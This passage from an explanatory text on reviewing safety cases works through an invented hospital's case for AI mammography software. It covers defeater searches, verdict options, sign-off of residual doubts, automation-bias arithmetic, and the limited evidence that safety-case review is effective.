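| Defeater search | Weak claims, evidence and reasoning anywhere in the argument | Hazards that the argument leaves out | Rises with the length of the case |
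| Counter-case | Whether related doubts together defeat an important claim | Doubts outside the chosen line of attack | Time to find evidence, after a defeater search |
| STPA | Missing feedback, conflicting instructions and duties without authority | Errors in the case's figures | A model of the system, and people who know the work |

The DeepMind reviewers spent four person-months in total on a defeater search, an analysis of routes to harm and three counter-cases, but the total does not show how long each took. The reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally by comparing likelihoods. The two people who did this found it useful for their own thinking but could not use the results directly. A reviewer who is short of time could leave out this formal weighing.

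How much effort a review needs should depend on the risk. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors in Britain, judges this risk by the worst harm the system could do and the chance that the case contains serious errors. It warns against using the risk claimed in the case. If a case wrongly concludes that a system is very safe, an assessor who trusted that conclusion would do a light review and might miss the error. The authors' experience doesn't settle how much effort is needed either, because new authors make mistakes through unfamiliarity and experienced ones through complacency.

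A reviewer of a case as short as the hospital's might begin with a checklist and then look for defeaters in every step that depends on people. One counter-case against the weakest important claim would probably be enough. STPA is worth the extra work here because the supplier, the board and the radiologists each control part of the outcome.

### Verdicts and signatures

The reviewer gives a verdict on the case, and the hospital decides whether to use the software. The reviewer needs at least four verdicts to choose from.

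| Verdict | When it fits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The authors have resolved every defeater, or a named person has accepted it as a residual doubt | The hospital may use the software until the case expires |
| Accept with conditions | The evidence supports the top claim as long as people do certain things | Use may begin when each condition has an owner, a measure and a date |
| Return for evidence | The top claim may be true, but the authors have not supplied evidence that they could obtain | The authors resubmit the case, and the hospital waits |
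| Reject | The evidence shows that the top claim is false, or no obtainable evidence could support it | The authors change the system or the claim |

If the radiologists' miss rate has not been measured, the correct verdict would be to return the case for evidence, because nobody can know whether the top claim is true without that figure. When a launch date is near, reviewers may be tempted to choose "accept with conditions" instead and treat a promise to measure the rate after launch as the condition.

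The ISA Working Group advises assessors to let the client comment on a report before it is final, but not to let the client veto it or require changes. The assessment applies to the final version of the case, so informal approval of a draft does not count. Assessors should also arrange in advance how to take an urgent concern to someone more senior than their usual contact.

A residual doubt needs a signature from someone who can control the risk and has the authority to accept it on the organisation's behalf. At the screening hospital, only the board can suspend the software, so the signature should come from a named member to whom the board has given that power. The radiologists should not sign, because they cannot change the staffing or the reading target. The reviewer should not sign either, because signing would give them a personal interest in defending the decision at the next review.

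The signed statement should describe the doubt, how many more cancers radiologists might miss if it is correct, and when the hospital will revisit it. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that reviewers estimate the remaining risk before they read the developer's estimate, so that it does not influence theirs. They also maintain that nobody can properly accept the remaining risk of a case while it still has defeaters that the authors have not dealt with, so signing cannot replace an investigation.

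### The completed screening review

This table lists the main defeater from each check of the invented hospital's case. "Confirmed" means evidence supports the doubt, and "open" means nobody has settled it.

| Check | Main defeater | What would resolve it | Missed cancers if it is correct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case leaves out images that the software cannot read | A count of these images, and a miss rate for them | 7.4 if they contain a fifth of the cancers | Open |
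| Users | One miss rate covers experts and generalists, and experts may do worse with the software | A larger trial with results for each group | 8.4 in the hospital's trial | Total confirmed, harm to experts open |
| Automation bias | Radiologists miss 60% of unmarked cancers when they use the software | A change in how they work, then a new planted-error test | 8.4 | Confirmed |
| Independence | The cancers that the software misses are also hard for people | Better software or better unaided detection of difficult cancers | 6.8 | Confirmed |
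| Responsibilities | Nobody tests software updates on the hospital's images | A named tester, with time and authority to delay an update | 6.4 if an update doubles the software's miss rate | Open |
| Adaptation | Radiologists may come to miss 80% of unmarked cancers | Regular planted images, with a threshold for action | 10.0 | Open |
| Bias | The authors may have left out unfavourable trials | A list of every trial that anyone started | 7.4 if radiologists dismiss 8% of marked cancers | Open |

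The effects overlap, so the reviewer must not add them up. The next table shows the total as three of them build on one another.

| | Missed cancers | Compared with the limit of 6 | Compared with 16 unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed in the case | 5.2 | 0.8 below | 10.8 fewer |
| With shared difficulty | 6.8 | 0.8 above | 9.2 fewer |
| With automation bias as well | 8.4 | 2.4 above | 7.6 fewer |
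| With adaptation as well | 10.0 | 4.0 above | 6.0 fewer |

The verdict is "reject" because the available evidence already shows that the top claim is false, although more evidence might change the total. Even without automation bias, the hospital would meet its limit only if radiologists dismissed no more than 3.9% of the marked cancers.

#### For and against using the software

The hospital may still have a good reason to use the software. Without it, the hospital's radiologists will go on missing 16 cancers in every 10,000 women, compared with about 8.4 with it, so a rule meant to protect women would leave more of them with undetected cancer. The limit of 6 would make sense as a condition for replacing a method that already met it, but the present method misses far more.

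However, the hospital chose the limit before it knew the result. If it drops the limit as soon as the software fails to meet it, the next set of authors will expect the same. The comparison with 16 also leaves out false alarms. Some women will have cancers missed that an unaided radiologist would have found.

Unaided reading by one radiologist is not the only alternative, either. Suppose two radiologists read every image without the software, neither knows what the other decided, and the hospital recalls a woman if either is suspicious. With the earlier miss rates of 10% for the 64 easy cancers and 60% for the 16 difficult ones, the number that both miss is:

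64 × 0.10² + 16 × 0.60² = 6.4

This is better than the 8.4 with one radiologist and the software, though it would take far more of the radiologists' time and might cause more false alarms. If the hospital can staff it, the argument that refusing the software would lead to more deaths is much weaker.

The software's advantage over a single unaided radiologist is also less secure than it looks. If radiologists came to miss 80% of unmarked cancers and dismissed 8% of marked ones, they would miss 12.2 in total, still fewer than the unaided radiologist's 16. If an untested update then doubled the share of cancers left unmarked, and those two rates stayed the same, the total would rise to 17.9, which is worse than before the hospital bought the software.

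If the hospital cannot provide a second radiologist, it could reasonably go ahead for a limited period, with a new safety case that claims only what the evidence supports. The conditions would be:

- The board replaces the limit openly, before any new results arrive, and publishes its reasons. A limit below 9.1 would need more evidence, because the planted-error test cannot rule out a total that high.
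- The new case compares the software with unaided reading by one and by two radiologists, and counts false alarms as well as missed cancers.
- The hospital gives the authors' full list of trials to the reviewer, and the new figures include all of them.
- Radiologists have enough time to examine unmarked images in full, even if this means reading fewer images a day.
- Staff count the images that the software cannot read and send them for unaided reading.
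- Nobody uses a software update until the hospital's physicists have tested it on the hospital's own images.
- Planted images continue for as long as the software is in use, and a named board member can suspend the software if radiologists miss 30 or more out of 40.
- The case expires after a year, and the same board member signs for the doubts that remain.

Giving the software only to the generalists might reduce the total further, to 7.6, but the evidence that it harms experts is too weak to make this a condition.

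### Does review work?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer, let alone on whether reviewing them does. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the method's value weak. They considered reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. The main earlier study of the method's effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. All three authors work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

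They ask whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, for example in following detailed technical standards. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, since most safety activities are equally hard to evaluate. To answer the question, they propose comparing rival explanations of how safety cases work. Researchers might learn, for instance, that safety cases help only when the people writing them expect a regulator to review them rigorously. They sketch a comparison of a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and conventional certification documents for aircraft software, with five years of safety records as the final measure. They admit that this study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

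Diemert and colleagues asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in a case. The most common methods were review by colleagues or others, searching for defeaters, and checklists. Participants preferred these to methods that calculate a confidence score. They mentioned obstacles including extra work, poor guidance and doubt about whether the methods could be trusted. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and the interviews did not test whether the practitioners' methods catch errors.

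The practitioners' caution about scores has some support. Diemert and colleagues describe work by Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce published examples of calculating such scores. They had little success or got implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to justify a critical system.

Evidence on socio-technical review is thinner still. In his March 2025 talk, Bloomfield listed "No studies on socio tech review" among his doubts about automating assurance cases, and added that such review can uncover hidden tasks and that users have different needs. Later work partly addresses this gap. The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's case examined human oversight and the organisation around the model, and recorded its method. But it covered only one case, and no second team reviewed that case with another method for comparison. Preston and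 colleagues studied projects instead of assurance cases, and Post and colleagues proposed a process for checking assumptions about people. Bloomfield's remark is therefore out of date if a worked example counts as a study, but none of these works measures how many socio-technical flaws reviewers find.

Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in assurance cases, such as a duty without an owner or a miss rate measured under the wrong conditions. They would randomly assign reviewers to use a checklist or a defeater search, then count the flaws each group found. Habli and colleagues list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases, but this study would be far cheaper than building the same system twice.

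Suppose that reviewers find 40% of the flaws with one method and 60% with the other. Detecting that difference would take about 97 attempts in each group, as in the planted-error test, where the percentages were the same. Ten reviewers with ten flaws each would be too few, because a reviewer who finds one flaw is more likely to find the next. If the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, the number of attempts needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which would require about 19 reviewers in each group. The result would apply most directly to short cases and reviewers without commercial pressure, so researchers would also need to observe reviews of real systems.
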